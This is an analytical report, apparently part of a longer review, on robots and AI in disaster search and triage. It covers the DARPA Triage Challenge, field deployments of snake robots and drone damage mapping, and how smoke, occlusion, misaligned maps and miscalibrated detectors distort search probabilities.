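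For the final, DARPA made this kind of teamwork the route to the main prize. The four best teams from the gates that also met the other entry conditions went on to runs with human medics. Each run worked as follows:

1. The team sent in its drones to start finding and assessing casualties.
2. The medics and the ground robots followed, with the medics allowed in ten minutes after the start. A phone showed the medics where each casualty was and whether the software considered the case urgent.
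3. From that moment, the condition of untreated casualties could worsen. Each one with a life-threatening injury had a preset time after which treatment would no longer help.
4. If a medic reached such a casualty with enough time left to treat the injury, the casualty counted as treated.
5. The software chose who should leave on the first evacuation vehicles, which had between 4 and 12 seats.

Teams were not allowed to make corrections themselves, but they could let their systems accept updates from medics. A medic who found that a casualty listed as dead was breathing could then enter that into the system.

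The share of severely injured casualties treated in time made up only 20% of the score. The machines' speed in locating and triaging casualties made up 25% each, and the two evacuation measures 15% each. A team also received 15 extra points if nobody was at the robots' controls for at least 60% of the run, as many points as it would get for treating three quarters of the casualties who would otherwise die. The final score therefore depended at least as much on how well the machines produced information as on how many people the medics reached.

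Casualties in the contest also did not get worse during the ten-minute head start when the drones searched alone, although DARPA defines severe bleeding as bleeding that needs treatment within five minutes. The score is realistic if drones reach a real scene before any medic does, because their search then delays no one's treatment. But if medics wait at the edge of the scene for the drones to fill in the map, people may die during the wait, and the contest's scoring would not include those deaths.

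Tucker (2026), in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*, says medics are meant to study the map of casualties in the ambulance on the way. Writing for the University of Maryland's news site, he watched the university's team, RoboScout, rehearse that summer at a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three four-legged robots searched for ten minutes. Two medics had tablets showing red pins for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead, and they divided the urgent cases between them before they ran in. One of them, James Martin, said afterwards that seeing live pictures from a distance had been "game-changing". He also thought that a manikin bleeding from the groin would have died without such quick treatment. He may well be right, but nobody ran the same pile-up without robots to find out how soon the medics would have reached it.

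### The 2026 final

RoboScout won the final and its $1.5 million prize. Herschbach (2026), also writing for the university, reports that it overtook DART to win. The team won another $12,500 for measuring vital signs. Its drones flew over open ground with colour and thermal cameras. Its ground robots, which also had radar and microphones, looked inside buildings and under vehicles. The software then inferred each casualty's triage status, including signs that no sensor had detected directly.

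The format again rewarded each team's best performances. In the semi-final, each team made two daytime and two night-time runs with medics, and only the better run of each pair counted. The two leading teams then competed for the championship prize with one run each, which is too few to show that RoboScout is more reliable than DART.

In the final, RoboScout and the medics working with it found every casualty that the organisers had placed, while medics working without robots found about half. This comparison comes from UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej*, a Polish-language summary of a report by the American technology site Ars Technica. If the two groups faced the same conditions, the benefit of using robots was very large.

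Whether they did is unclear. The summary has no details of the unaided runs, and DARPA's rules for the final make no provision for any. Nine days after the awards ceremony, DARPA's results page listed the scores for 2024 and 2025 but none for the final. Four things would need to be known before anyone could rely on the comparison:

- How long did the unaided medics have? In a 25-minute run, the drones could search for all 25 minutes and the medics for only 15. If the unaided medics also had 15, part of the difference is simply extra searching time.
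- Did they search the same course, with the casualties in the same places and the same smoke and darkness?
- Were they the same medics, and if so, which run came first? Medics who had already seen the course would do better the second time.
- What counted as finding someone? If a robot's report was enough for one group while the other had to reach the casualty on foot, the figures measure different things.

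The figure also covers only whether casualties were found, and they may not have been correctly triaged or treated in time. It comes from the winning team. The other semi-finalists may have done less well, and a buyer would want to see their results too.

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, drew a much stronger conclusion. Herschbach quotes him as saying that the agency had "decisively proven" that teams of humans and machines outperform the alternatives. The final could rank such teams against each other. To show that they outperform medics alone, DARPA would have to publish the unaided runs, preferably several, because both medics' and robots' performance can vary from run to run.

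UA.News also reports that RoboScout used manual control for almost 40% of each run, although its systems can operate autonomously. The scoring rules may explain this, because the bonus required only 60% autonomy and a sensible team would use nearly all of the remaining time to steer the robots past obstacles or towards a better view. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the robots needed help, especially as DARPA counted all the time an operator spent within reach of the controls, even if the operator didn't touch them. The triage judgements had to remain automatic throughout, but a person who steers the camera still affects what the software sees, so a success rate with 40% manual control does not carry over to a disaster where the radio link fails.

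### What simulated wounds cannot show

Someone who has lost a lot of blood often has a racing pulse and pale, cool skin, but an actor with a painted wound has the pulse and temperature of a healthy person lying down. Software trained on actors therefore learns what a wound looks like without learning the body's response to it. A real casualty may show that response even when the wound is hidden.

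The vital-signs gate has a related weakness. A reported heart rate counts as correct if it is within 5 beats a minute of the true value, and a breathing rate if it is within 3 breaths a minute. A program that always reported 75 beats and 15 breaths would be right about anyone with a heart rate of 70 to 80 and a breathing rate of 12 to 18, which are ordinary for a healthy adult at rest. Three such casualties would be enough to meet the minimum for the prize. The faulty heart-rate network that Hughes and colleagues tested would look quite accurate on resting actors. DARPA made it harder to score well this way by including casualties with different levels of activity, but exercise raises the heart rate without the other effects of blood loss.

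The staging can also give the software clues that it won't have in a real disaster. Actors can't stop breathing for long, so organisers may prefer manikins for the dead and for the worst wounds. At the rehearsal that Tucker watched, the casualty with a severed arm and a bleeding groin was a manikin. Software trained on enough scenes like that could learn to associate plastic skin with a critical injury. There is no evidence that any team's software did so. Organisers could check by using both actors and manikins in every category and comparing the error rates.

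Another limitation is that the organisers had to define injuries by signs that a robot could observe. Under the rules for the final, blood on at least four regions of the body counts as severe bleeding. A man who had carried his injured daughter out of a building might meet that definition, while someone bleeding into the abdomen would not. According to UA.News, RoboScout did identify three casualties who seemed stable at first and then got worse from internal bleeding, which is encouraging because a single quick check would miss such people. But the organisers also had to decide how the internal bleeding would appear, and it may appear differently in real patients.

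Real disasters will also include cases that nobody thought to stage. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, RoboScout's engineer Joshua Gaus points out that people are good at recognising unusual cases, whereas robots miss what their training data did not include. The contest's rules partly explain why that data is narrow. DARPA supplied recordings from the US Army's Institute of Surgical Research and let teams record at its events, but it prohibited self-funded teams from collecting or using any other human-subject data for the contest because it could not supervise such research. DARPA-funded teams needed its approval. These rules are reasonable protections for patients, but they also meant that most developers had to train their systems on data from actors.

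DARPA did use data from real patients in a separate part of the programme, the Data competition, where algorithms used trauma centre records to predict which patients would need a life-saving intervention. In 2025 the leading team, MSAI, scored 25.87 with extended health records and 25.53 with vital signs alone, so nearly all the information useful to that system came from vital signs. This supports measuring vital signs early, but it doesn't show that a robot can measure them well enough. The rules describe this second stage of triage as using sensors placed on the casualty, whereas the robots measured actors from a distance.

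According to UA.News, Jeremy Pamplin, the retired army doctor who manages the programme, said after three years of competition that the teams' models still had to be checked against data from real trauma patients, because they had trained mostly under simulated conditions. For the robots, that would mean recording real patients with the same cameras and radar, at the same distances, and comparing the software's findings with the hospital's later diagnoses.

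## What have robots and AI achieved in real disasters?

Responders first used robots in the emergency phase of a disaster in September 2001, at the ruins of the World Trade Center. The robots searched the rubble for survivors and bodies, but they kept getting stuck or breaking down. Robin Murphy, an American roboticist, took part through the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), which she later directed. She has since helped bring land, aerial and marine robots to 27 more disasters, and her case studies describe how the robots fell short in the field.

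Most of the causes she recorded are mundane. In a 2003 exercise, researchers and a rescue team from Indiana used four robots to search a demolished library for manikins. Many of the searchers missed manikins because the building was dark, the cameras had a narrow view and the sensors were awkwardly placed. Wireless robots lost their connection in the rubble, and background noise kept voice commands from working. The rescuers' protective equipment made it hard to see the screens and control the robots. All of these problems also occur in real collapses.

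David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, drew a general rule from Murphy's cases and named it Murphy's Law of Autonomy, after her. The rule is that a robot system in the field will be less autonomous than its designers intended, which will create or worsen gaps in coordination with the people who have the problem. For example, a team that expects its software to sort drone images may arrive with too few people to sort them by hand.

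### Snake robots in Venezuela

Two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 5,000 people. Beatriz Gonzalez, a Venezuelan living in Atlanta, wanted to find a machine that could see inside the collapsed buildings. Stepler (2026), in *‘Snakebots’ assist Venezuelan earthquake victims*, reports that she asked Grok, X's chatbot, who could help. It returned a 2017 article about Carnegie Mellon University's snake robots. She emailed Howie Choset, whose laboratory builds them, and within 24 hours his team was in Miami waiting for a flight.

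The team worked in La Guaira, one of the hardest-hit cities, from 30 June to 3 July, alongside the Venezuelan and Colombian Red Cross and Mexico's Topos rescue brigade. By then six days had passed since the earthquakes. Commercial UAV News, a drone trade publication, puts the best chance of finding survivors in the first 72 hours.

The robot has a camera at the front. An operator steers it from outside through a cable, and software coordinates the joints along its body so that it moves in the chosen direction. Rescue workers and local civilians watched the video and interpreted it without help from the software. The only AI recommendation in the mission seems to have been Grok's, which led Gonzalez to the laboratory.

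Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026), an Argentine press report on the mission, describes a building where search dogs had detected no survivors but infrared cameras had indicated that someone might be inside. The operator drove the robot between 4.5 and 6 metres into an opening that rescuers could not have entered safely, and the team concluded that nobody was inside, living or dead.

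The robots found no survivors at any of the sites the team inspected, while rescuers saved nearly 6,500 people in the disaster as a whole. Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela* also mentions equipment failures, changing conditions and language barriers, and one of the two operators had to make repairs during the searches. Power, transport and communications mattered as much as the robots' ability to move.

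The mission's claimed value was that it ruled places out. Gonzalez told Stepler that "even validating no one is there" was "a huge value", and the university adds that an empty result reassured relatives. Choset had sat outside one building with a woman who did not know whether her husband was alive. An empty view helps the search itself if it frees a crew to go somewhere more promising.

The usefulness of an empty camera view depends on how much of the void the camera could see. Suppose the infrared reading left a 30% chance that someone was inside. If the camera would have shown that person nine times out of ten, an empty view cuts the chance to about 4%, and the crew can reasonably leave. If slabs hid half of the space, the chance falls only to about 18%, still high enough to justify another look. Carnegie Mellon's account has no estimate of what the camera might have missed, and no record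 of where the crews went instead or whether they found anyone there.

### Mexico City, nine years earlier

The same laboratory had taken a snake robot to Mexico City after the earthquake of September 2017. The operator, Matt Travers, spent three days with one team of Red Cross workers. They used the robot once and the team's listening equipment only twice. In IEEE Spectrum's *What CMU's Snake Robot Team Learned While Searching for Mexican Earthquake Survivors*, Travers explains that it was hard for anyone to get onto the sites, whatever their tools.

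In its one deployment, the snake robot gave rescuers a view of two voids that conventional search cameras could not reach. Whitman, Zevallos and colleagues (2018) report in *Snake Robot Urban Search After the 2017 Mexico City Earthquake* that this view confirmed an open area in the building was unoccupied. The robot found no survivors.

Travers also saw why cameras play a small part in searching rubble. The rescuers relied mainly on dogs and microphones, because smell and sound travel through concrete much better than light does. A camera helps when there is an opening to look into, but rescuers usually use a camera on a stick, which can't see round a bend. The snake robot did much better. Above all, the rescuers asked for microphones and speakers, so that they could listen from deeper inside the building, but Carnegie Mellon still mentions only a camera in its account of the robot in Venezuela.

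The laboratory's mission in Mexico covered a single building, and its later mission in Venezuela covered several sites, so the laboratory has become better at getting its robots to where rescuers can use them. Neither mission tested whether software can choose where to search.

Other ground robots have done similar work. When a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, near Miami, in 2021, the manufacturer Teledyne FLIR sent at least two small robots with thermal sensors and all-round cameras, according to the Miami Herald's *‘Send the robots in first.’ Unmanned devices search condo collapse*. BBC Science Focus' *9 ingenious rescue robots set to become the lifesavers of tomorrow* mentions a four-legged robot, Spot, that entered a collapsed New York car park in April 2023 because the ruins were too unstable for fire crews. Robots used this way are helpful even if they find no one, because they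 face a risk that a firefighter might otherwise have faced.

### Damage maps after two hurricanes

AI has played a larger part in assessing buildings for damage. After a storm, emergency managers need to know which areas are damaged so they can decide where to send aid and by what route. Drones can photograph those areas, but at recent disasters drone teams delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on the scene could review.

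Murphy's group built software to do the first sorting and used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, describe it as the first AI system to assess building damage from drone images in an actual disaster response. Drones had flown at least 16 earlier disasters without such a system. Microsoft researchers had already used AI on satellite images in 2023, after the earthquake in Turkey and a tornado in Mississippi.

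The system works in five steps:

1. A drone photographs the area, and mapping software stitches the photographs into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
2. An existing database supplies the outline of each building.
3. A neural network gives the pixels of each building a damage label, on a scale that runs from no damage to destroyed.
4. The software adds up the pixel labels inside each outline to get a single label for the building.
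5. Researchers inspect the results by hand before sending them to emergency managers.

The software labelled 415 buildings in Florida in about 18 minutes, or less than three seconds each. The researchers also ran it on images that a crewed aircraft had taken of flooding in Pennsylvania. The material varied widely:

| Place | Date (2024) | Size of the files | Ground covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
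| Branford, Florida (Debby) | 6 August | 14.1 GB | 4.5 cm across |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania (Debby, crewed aircraft) | 16 August | 456 GB | 9–11 cm across |
| Mayo, Florida (Helene) | 27 September | 7.0 GB | 1.65 cm across |
| Dekle Beach, Florida (Helene) | 28 September | 0.015 GB | 25.3 cm across |

The 18 minutes made little difference to how soon anyone could act. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, an account of the same work, that each set of images took about a day to reach them after they heard that it existed, because the field teams had weak connections and more urgent uses for them. The software was meant to bring decisions forward by at least a day, but the images first had to reach a remote laboratory, so much of the delay remained. The team now recommends taking the computers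 into the field with the drones.

At Dekle Beach, the field team shrank the image to 15 megabytes so that it would arrive sooner. Each pixel then covered as much ground as about 235 pixels in the Mayo image, so the researchers judged the software's labels invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the software on the full-resolution image, 82.6% of the labels were different. They also had to move misplaced building outlines by hand, which took more time.

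The figure of 415 buildings appears to include some whose labels no emergency manager ever received. The Helene part of the figure covers Taylor County, where Dekle Beach is, and the file sizes match the Mayo and Dekle Beach images added together. "Assessed" here means only that the software produced a label.

The software's accuracy in the two hurricanes is unknown, because nobody compared its labels with inspections on the ground. In an earlier test on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that it had not seen in training, its macro F1 score was 0.554. For each damage class, F1 combines the share of the software's labels that are right (*P*) with the share of the buildings in that class that it finds (*R*).

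*F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)*

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five classes. Software would score 0.55 if, in every class, it found 55% of the buildings and 55% of the labels it assigned were correct. Random guessing scored 0.175, so the software had learned something useful, but a manager should expect many wrong labels.

The deployment also fits Murphy's Law of Autonomy. The researchers had to check every output themselves, which they say cannot continue if the system is to be used more widely. Coordination suffered because the first maps needed special software, and during Debby the only specialist who could read them soon had too much work. For Helene, the team added spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses.

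Emergency managers used the output, but the team has not yet measured whether it led to faster or better decisions. When 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies attended training, they asked only one question about how the model had performed in evaluation. They mostly wanted to know whether the results would fit into their existing work. That is understandable, since an accurate map is useless if nobody can open it, but it means they may not notice when the labels are bad. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season and 11 said maybe.

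A damage map can help set priorities, but it ranks buildings by damage rather than people by need. A destroyed house may be empty because its owners left before the storm, and somebody in an undamaged house may need help because their oxygen machine has lost power.

### Searching drone images for missing people

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a mountain trail in Nara, Japan, on 10 April 2023. The police searched with helicopters and 26 officers, and dog teams joined them. The police decided against using drones because the dense tree canopy made success unlikely. After the official search ended on 13 April, her family brought in private teams from the United States, whose drones collected 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video.

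People searched these images by eye and with a program called Loc8 but found no sign of her. On 3 May the family asked CRASAR for help. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) reports that CRASAR applied three computer-vision methods and identified only four images that might show signs of a person. The family ended the private search on 30 May, and she was still missing when CRASAR's researchers wrote about the search that year.

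One of the methods, a neural detector, had done well on a benchmark of photographs from mountain-search exercises. According to *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), this detector and an anomaly-detection program processed 18,759 frames without producing a useful lead. The detector often labelled rocks and branches as people, an error that *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (2023) calls particularly common in field data.

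Some of the images also showed members of the search team, which provided an unplanned test of the detector. It missed people who were certainly there. Wu-Murad may not have been in any of the images, since the people who studied them did not find her either. But because the detector missed searchers who were in view, a commander would have little reason to rule out an area when it found no one there.

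Similar software has succeeded elsewhere. In Poland in 2021, a detection program called SARUAV found a missing man in aerial photographs, which helped mountain rescuers reach him alive. In the Italian Alps in 2025, software flagged a missing climber's helmet in drone images months after he had disappeared. This narrowed the search in dangerous terrain and led rescuers to his body.

These searches are not enough to calculate a success rate. That would require records of every search that used the same software, including those where it found nobody, and of how many false sightings people had to check each time. The conditions would matter too, because a bright helmet on bare rock is much easier to spot than a hiker under trees.

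Emergency agencies already use AI detectors without such figures. *AegisBench* (2026) describes agencies that fly search patterns and run detectors over the footage, so that one operator can review ground that would take a team days to walk. It also notes that earlier benchmarks did not systematically measure these detectors in the conditions that lead to real missions, such as floods, wildfires, storms and darkness.

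### How much the field record can support

Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the machines. Carnegie Mellon wrote about its own robots, and the Miami Herald quoted a vice president of the manufacturer calling them "exactly the right tool". The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli Drones Aid Earthquake Rescue Efforts in Venezuela* (2026) reports that a Mexican rescue brigade used Israeli technology to reach areas too dangerous for people, and Commercial UAV News explains how thermal drones can help find survivors. These reports of access and capability are useful, but they don't describe results.

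In *CMU's Snakebot honored for search and rescue work after Mexico City earthquake*, Aupperlee reports that CRASAR named the snake robot its Ground Rescue Robot of the Year, although the robot had found no survivors. The award is defensible, because few research robots get inside a collapsed building, and Choset said that making robots relevant to rescue workers may be harder than making them work. But anyone who saw only the award's title would probably assume that the robot had rescued someone.

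The marine award that year went to EMILY, a surfboard-sized robot that lifeguards use to carry rescue lines and tow people to safety. Rescuers have used it to help refugees crossing the Mediterranean. It is one of the few robots in this record that directly helped save living people, which it did by towing them.

The best evidence of failure comes from researchers, such as Manzini and Murphy, who published their own systems' failures. Their systems therefore look worse than those nobody has written about, and a rescue service that compared products by counting reported failures would penalise the most open developers. A robot that broke down on the first day, or never got past the police cordon, may leave no record.

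These cases also have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many people rescuers would have found in the same places and time without the machines. Crews could make future deployments more informative, without running an experiment, by recording their plan before the robot's report arrives and what they do afterwards. At the building in La Guaira, such a record would have shown whether the crew had been about to dig, in which case the robot saved them hours of work, or had already decided to leave, in which case it reassured people but did not change the search.

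Evidence is scarcest for triage, because no software in these deployments ranked living casualties by urgency. Some software labelled buildings and flagged possible people in photographs, while the snake robots' software only coordinated their joints. A company that cites real disasters as proof that its triage system works should therefore have to show that the system ranked casualties there and that someone later checked the ranking against the casualties' medical records.

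## What happens when smoke, rubble or unfamiliar scenes mislead the sensors?

The detector that missed searchers on the mountain in Nara had found 84% of the people in a standard set of test photographs, according to *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*. It failed without any tampering, because the images from the search differed from the ones it had learned from. Smoke, dust, darkness, heat, noise and rubble can also spoil the data, a problem engineers call degraded sensing. A rescue team can work with a poor sensor if it knows how poor the sensor is, but software that keeps ranking places and people as if the sensor were working normally can mislead the team.

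### How the errors arise

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, which warm debris emits just as bodies do. A warm pipe in the shade may look like an arm. Concrete that has been in the sun all afternoon can match the temperature of skin or clothing, so a person lying on it has no visible outline. Engineers call this loss of contrast thermal crossover. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that thermal crossover made detection less reliable, although the targets were drones, not people.

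Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Smoke and dust particles scatter the pulses, which weakens the reflections from walls and adds false ones from the air. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) compared clear air, light smoke and dense smoke in a tunnel, with the smoke made by a theatrical fog machine. The robot's lidar map got worse as the smoke thickened. A robot that steers by matching walls to its map can then lose track of where it is.

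Microphones have a similar problem. Software can pick out a voice only if enough of it is louder than the noise at the same frequencies. In open air, the pressure of a sound halves each time the distance doubles, so a generator two metres from the microphone can drown out someone shouting from twenty metres away. A flying drone makes its own noise within centimetres of the microphone. In these conditions, a recording without voices is very weak evidence that nobody called.

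A correct sighting can still be mapped in the wrong place. If a drone's camera points straight down from 80 metres and the software has its angle wrong by two degrees, the mapped position will be off by nearly three metres. If the camera is tilted at 45 degrees, the same mistake shifts the position by between five and six metres, which in a collapsed block of flats may put it in the flat next door.

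### People who are hard to see

In *NOMAD*, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) measured how much detection worsens when something hides part of the body. They used a drone to film 100 actors walking, lying down and hiding behind obstacles at 12 sites, and recorded each routine from five distances between 10 and 90 metres. Annotators marked the actor in 42,825 frames and graded the visible share of the body on a ten-point scale.

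Three widely used detectors did reasonably well from 10 metres when the whole body was visible. Their accuracy dropped sharply with distance, and it also dropped when part of the body was hidden, even at 10 metres. The detectors were trained on photographs taken from the ground, so training on aerial images should recover some of the loss. But every test frame showed at least part of an actor's body, so the results overstate how well the detectors would do in a collapsed building, where many people are completely covered.

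Clothing and movement also affect detection. For *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, engineers at Numberz.ai flew a drone over a trail and recorded how often a person was among a detector's 16 best candidates. At 117 metres, the best set-up listed a walker in red among them in 92% of frames. When someone in earth-coloured clothes kept still, no set-up exceeded 7.5% from 60 metres or higher. A bright vest raised the figure to as much as 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90. The footage covers only one site and one or two people. Pose and tree cover also changed along with height, so the test cannot separate their effects.

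Still, a lost person is likely to be harder to detect than the people in the training photographs. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* notes that people in these photographs often wear bright, clean clothes and stand in the open, whereas searchers often find missing people muddy and in shelter. If a rescue service measures its probability of detection with volunteers in safety vests, the figure in its search plan will be too high.

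*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* describes a different method, which has produced the best result for finding people under trees. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber combined thermal images from many points along a flight path, which blurs the leaves and keeps the ground sharp. Their drone found 38 of 42 hidden people with one false alert. But it flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre per second, and eight flights covered about 6 hectares. At that rate, searching 60 hectares (0.6 square kilometres) would take about eighty flights.

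### Test scores that do not carry over

Developers can unknowingly overestimate a detector if they split frames from the same flight between training and testing, because frames recorded seconds apart are almost identical. The Numberz.ai team tested this effect on a public set of thermal images. Its small detector found 32.7% of the people with the published division into training and test images, but the detector found only 12.3% when the team kept whole recordings out of the training. The team had to infer where each recording began and ended, and it calls the comparison exploratory. In a repackaged set of mountain-search photographs, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

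A standard detector did much better, finding 54.5% of the people in thermal recordings it had not trained on. But its false alarm rate was hard to predict in new places. When the team set the detector's threshold on mountain photographs from one location and used the same threshold at others, it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended.

A newer version of the damage-mapping software used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene seems to have worked better in new locations during a recent exercise. In May 2026, drone teams in Florida and Missouri practised sending images to a central office. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026, *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*) ran the software on nine of the resulting maps, and it labelled about 83% of the 320 buildings correctly. They saw no obvious drop in accuracy in Missouri, although the earlier version had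 performed poorly in the mountains of Pennsylvania.

For comparison with that score, a program that called every building undamaged would have been right about 90% of the time, because only 31 of the buildings had any damage. The team describes the software's building assessment as mature but also says the exercise was a weak test of recognising disaster damage. The second judgement seems safer to act on.

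### When the map is out of place

The same software did far worse on roads. It labelled 35.3% of their length as damaged, when the team expected about 5%. On one map it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. Shadows, dark tar and overhanging trees contributed, but the main cause seems to have been that the lines on the road map were misaligned with the roads in the images, so the software was partly assessing the ground beside the road.

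Building outlines laid over drone maps are often in the wrong place. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters*, compared 21,619 building outlines with drone maps from nine disasters. On average, the outlines were 2.77 metres away from the buildings. The errors come from the satellite images behind the outlines, the tracing of the outlines, the difference in scale between satellite and drone images, the drone's GPS and the software that stitches its photographs together. The direction and distance of the errors varied even within a single map, so shifting all the outlines by the same amount would not fix them.

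An error of that size can change a building's damage label. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, labelled the buildings at Dekle Beach twice from the same full-resolution image, once with the outlines as supplied and once with the outlines corrected by hand. The label changed for 39.1% of the buildings.

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, examined 657 kilometres of mapped road lines and found that 59 kilometres missed the road. These errors would have given the wrong label to about 8% of the blocked, flooded or damaged stretches. After the two hurricanes, responders quickly inspected roads that the software marked as damaged, to see whether their vehicles could get through, but largely ignored the label "clear". An ambulance crew may therefore be the first to discover that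 a road marked clear is flooded.

### One wrong number in the search plan

In the two-area search for the missing walker, area A started with a probability of 0.6 and area B with 0.4, and a search of either area had a 0.5 chance of detecting her if she was there. Suppose that smoke drifts over A while the drone is there and cuts that chance to 0.1. The drone finds nothing. The chance that she was in A and the drone missed her is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the updated probabilities should be 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.40) = 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B.

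Software that still uses 0.5 calculates the reverse, 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B, and sends the drone to B. If the smoke has cleared by then, this is a mistake, because searching A again would have a 0.29 chance of success and searching B only 0.21.

If the smoke is still there, B happens to be the right choice, since a second pass over A would have only about a 6% chance of finding the walker. The error does harm later, if a commander relies on the software's figures to decide whether to end the search. Once the drone has searched B in clear air and found nothing, the software reports that the plan had a 50% chance of finding the walker, when it really had 26%. Repeating the search makes the gap wider. After four passes through the smoke, the software calculates a 94% chance that the drone would have found anyone in A, but the true figure is 34% even if each pass is an independent attempt.

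Triage software can make the same mistake about a person. If dust hides a casualty's chest, the program that checks for breathing detects no movement, and if it reports this as "not breathing", it treats a failed measurement as a sign of death.

### Confidence scores and warnings

One remedy is to calibrate the detector so that its confidence scores match how often it is right. In Nara, the scores were far too high. The detector marked possible people in 1,377 images with at least 60% confidence, so more than 800 of those images should have shown a person. The researchers reviewed them all, along with images flagged by an earlier version of the detector, and passed four on to the search team. Some of the others may have shown searchers, so the exact error is unknown.

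Developers can correct the scores with a set of labelled images, but the correction works only for similar scenes, and at the start of a search nobody has labelled images of the mountain being searched. The Numberz.ai team plans to test calibration with images from the site that are known to contain no people. That could limit false alarms, but it can't show how many people the detector misses.

A search team could estimate how often its detector misses people by having ten volunteers in drab clothes lie down in similar terrain and flying over them. If the detector found one of the ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test would therefore reveal a detector that finds almost nobody when the plan assumes 90%, but it could not distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 40%.

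Another remedy is software that recognises when its input is unfamiliar or degraded. For example, *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) describes a navigation system that estimates how much light gets through the smoke. When the estimate falls too low, the system relies less on the camera and more on radar. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) explains that lidar is harder to check this way, because the shape of the room, the surfaces or the robot's own movement can also cause missing or distorted reflections. The system it describes therefore combines several signs before switching to radar.

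These warnings can catch a bad image, but they help less when a clear image does not show the person. A sharp photograph of a forest looks normal whether or not someone is lying under the trees. For damage maps, Manzini and colleagues leave software that automatically flags unfamiliar scenes to future work.

### Two sensors with the same weakness

Combining sensors helps when one works where another fails. Radar passes through smoke with little scattering because its waves are much longer than light waves. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), a robot learned a route with lidar on a clear day, then followed it with radar through a 20-by-20-metre area filled with dense chemical smoke. The smoke badly degraded the lidar but did not affect the radar. In the outdoor smoke test in *AF-RLIO* (2025), a method that relied on lidar and motion sensors failed immediately. Radar alone tracked the robot's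 position fairly well, but less accurately than radar combined with lidar, because lidar was better wherever the air was clear.

These experiments show that a robot can navigate through smoke, not that it can find a person there. But a robot that can track its own position can at least record the right location for anything it detects.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on why the first one fails. Suppose a drone searches A with a colour camera and a thermal camera, and each has a 0.5 chance of detecting the walker if she is there. If their misses are independent, both will miss her a quarter of the time, and an empty search lowers the probability that she is in A from 0.6 to 0.27. If dense leaves hide her from both cameras, the second camera adds nothing and the probability should fall only to 0.43. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Software that assumes independence will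 still lower the probability to 0.27, underestimating the chance that she is there.

Two different sensors can also fail together if they share a computer, a battery or a faulty position estimate, and two detectors can miss the same people if their training photographs share a gap. The relevant measurement is how often the second sensor finds people the first one missed, in the conditions that caused the miss. A second program that only checks the first one's candidates cannot find anyone who is not among them. Within that limit, the Numberz.ai team raised the share of people found from 44.9% to 53.7% by using a larger model to re-score the 16 best candidates in each image.

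### Areas that nobody has effectively searched

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much can depend on how searchers interpret a search that finds nothing. The aircraft's two flight recorders each had an underwater sound beacon. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing, and sonar searches elsewhere also failed. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, then drew a new probability map that allowed for the chance that each earlier search had missed the wreck. Searchers using the map found the wreck within a week, apparently in an area that the listening ships had covered. Both beacons had probably failed, and because they had been through the same crash, their silence should not have counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

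The statistician A. H. Welsh comments in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the team would not have found the wreck if it had ruled out the area as already searched. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) repeats the original paper's suggestion that it would have been better to calculate the probability of beacon failure and the location of the wreck together.

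The same approach works for the walker. Suppose the planners think there is a 50% chance that smoke cut the probability of detection in A from 0.5 to 0.1. After the empty search, the probability that the walker is in A is 0.51. The chance that smoke reduced detection also rises, from 50% to 57%, because a failing sensor is more likely to find nothing. The planners still have to estimate the initial 50%, but a rough estimate is better than leaving out the possibility of smoke.

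A team without time for this can record A as "not effectively searched" and leave its probability at 0.6. The correct value is 0.57, so this rule is off by 0.03, whereas treating the flight as a normal search is off by about 0.15. The label should also give the reason, since smoke may clear in an hour and a dog team might search the ground under the trees that afternoon. In a large fire, though, most of the map could get this label, and the commander would still have to choose between areas using the original probabilities.

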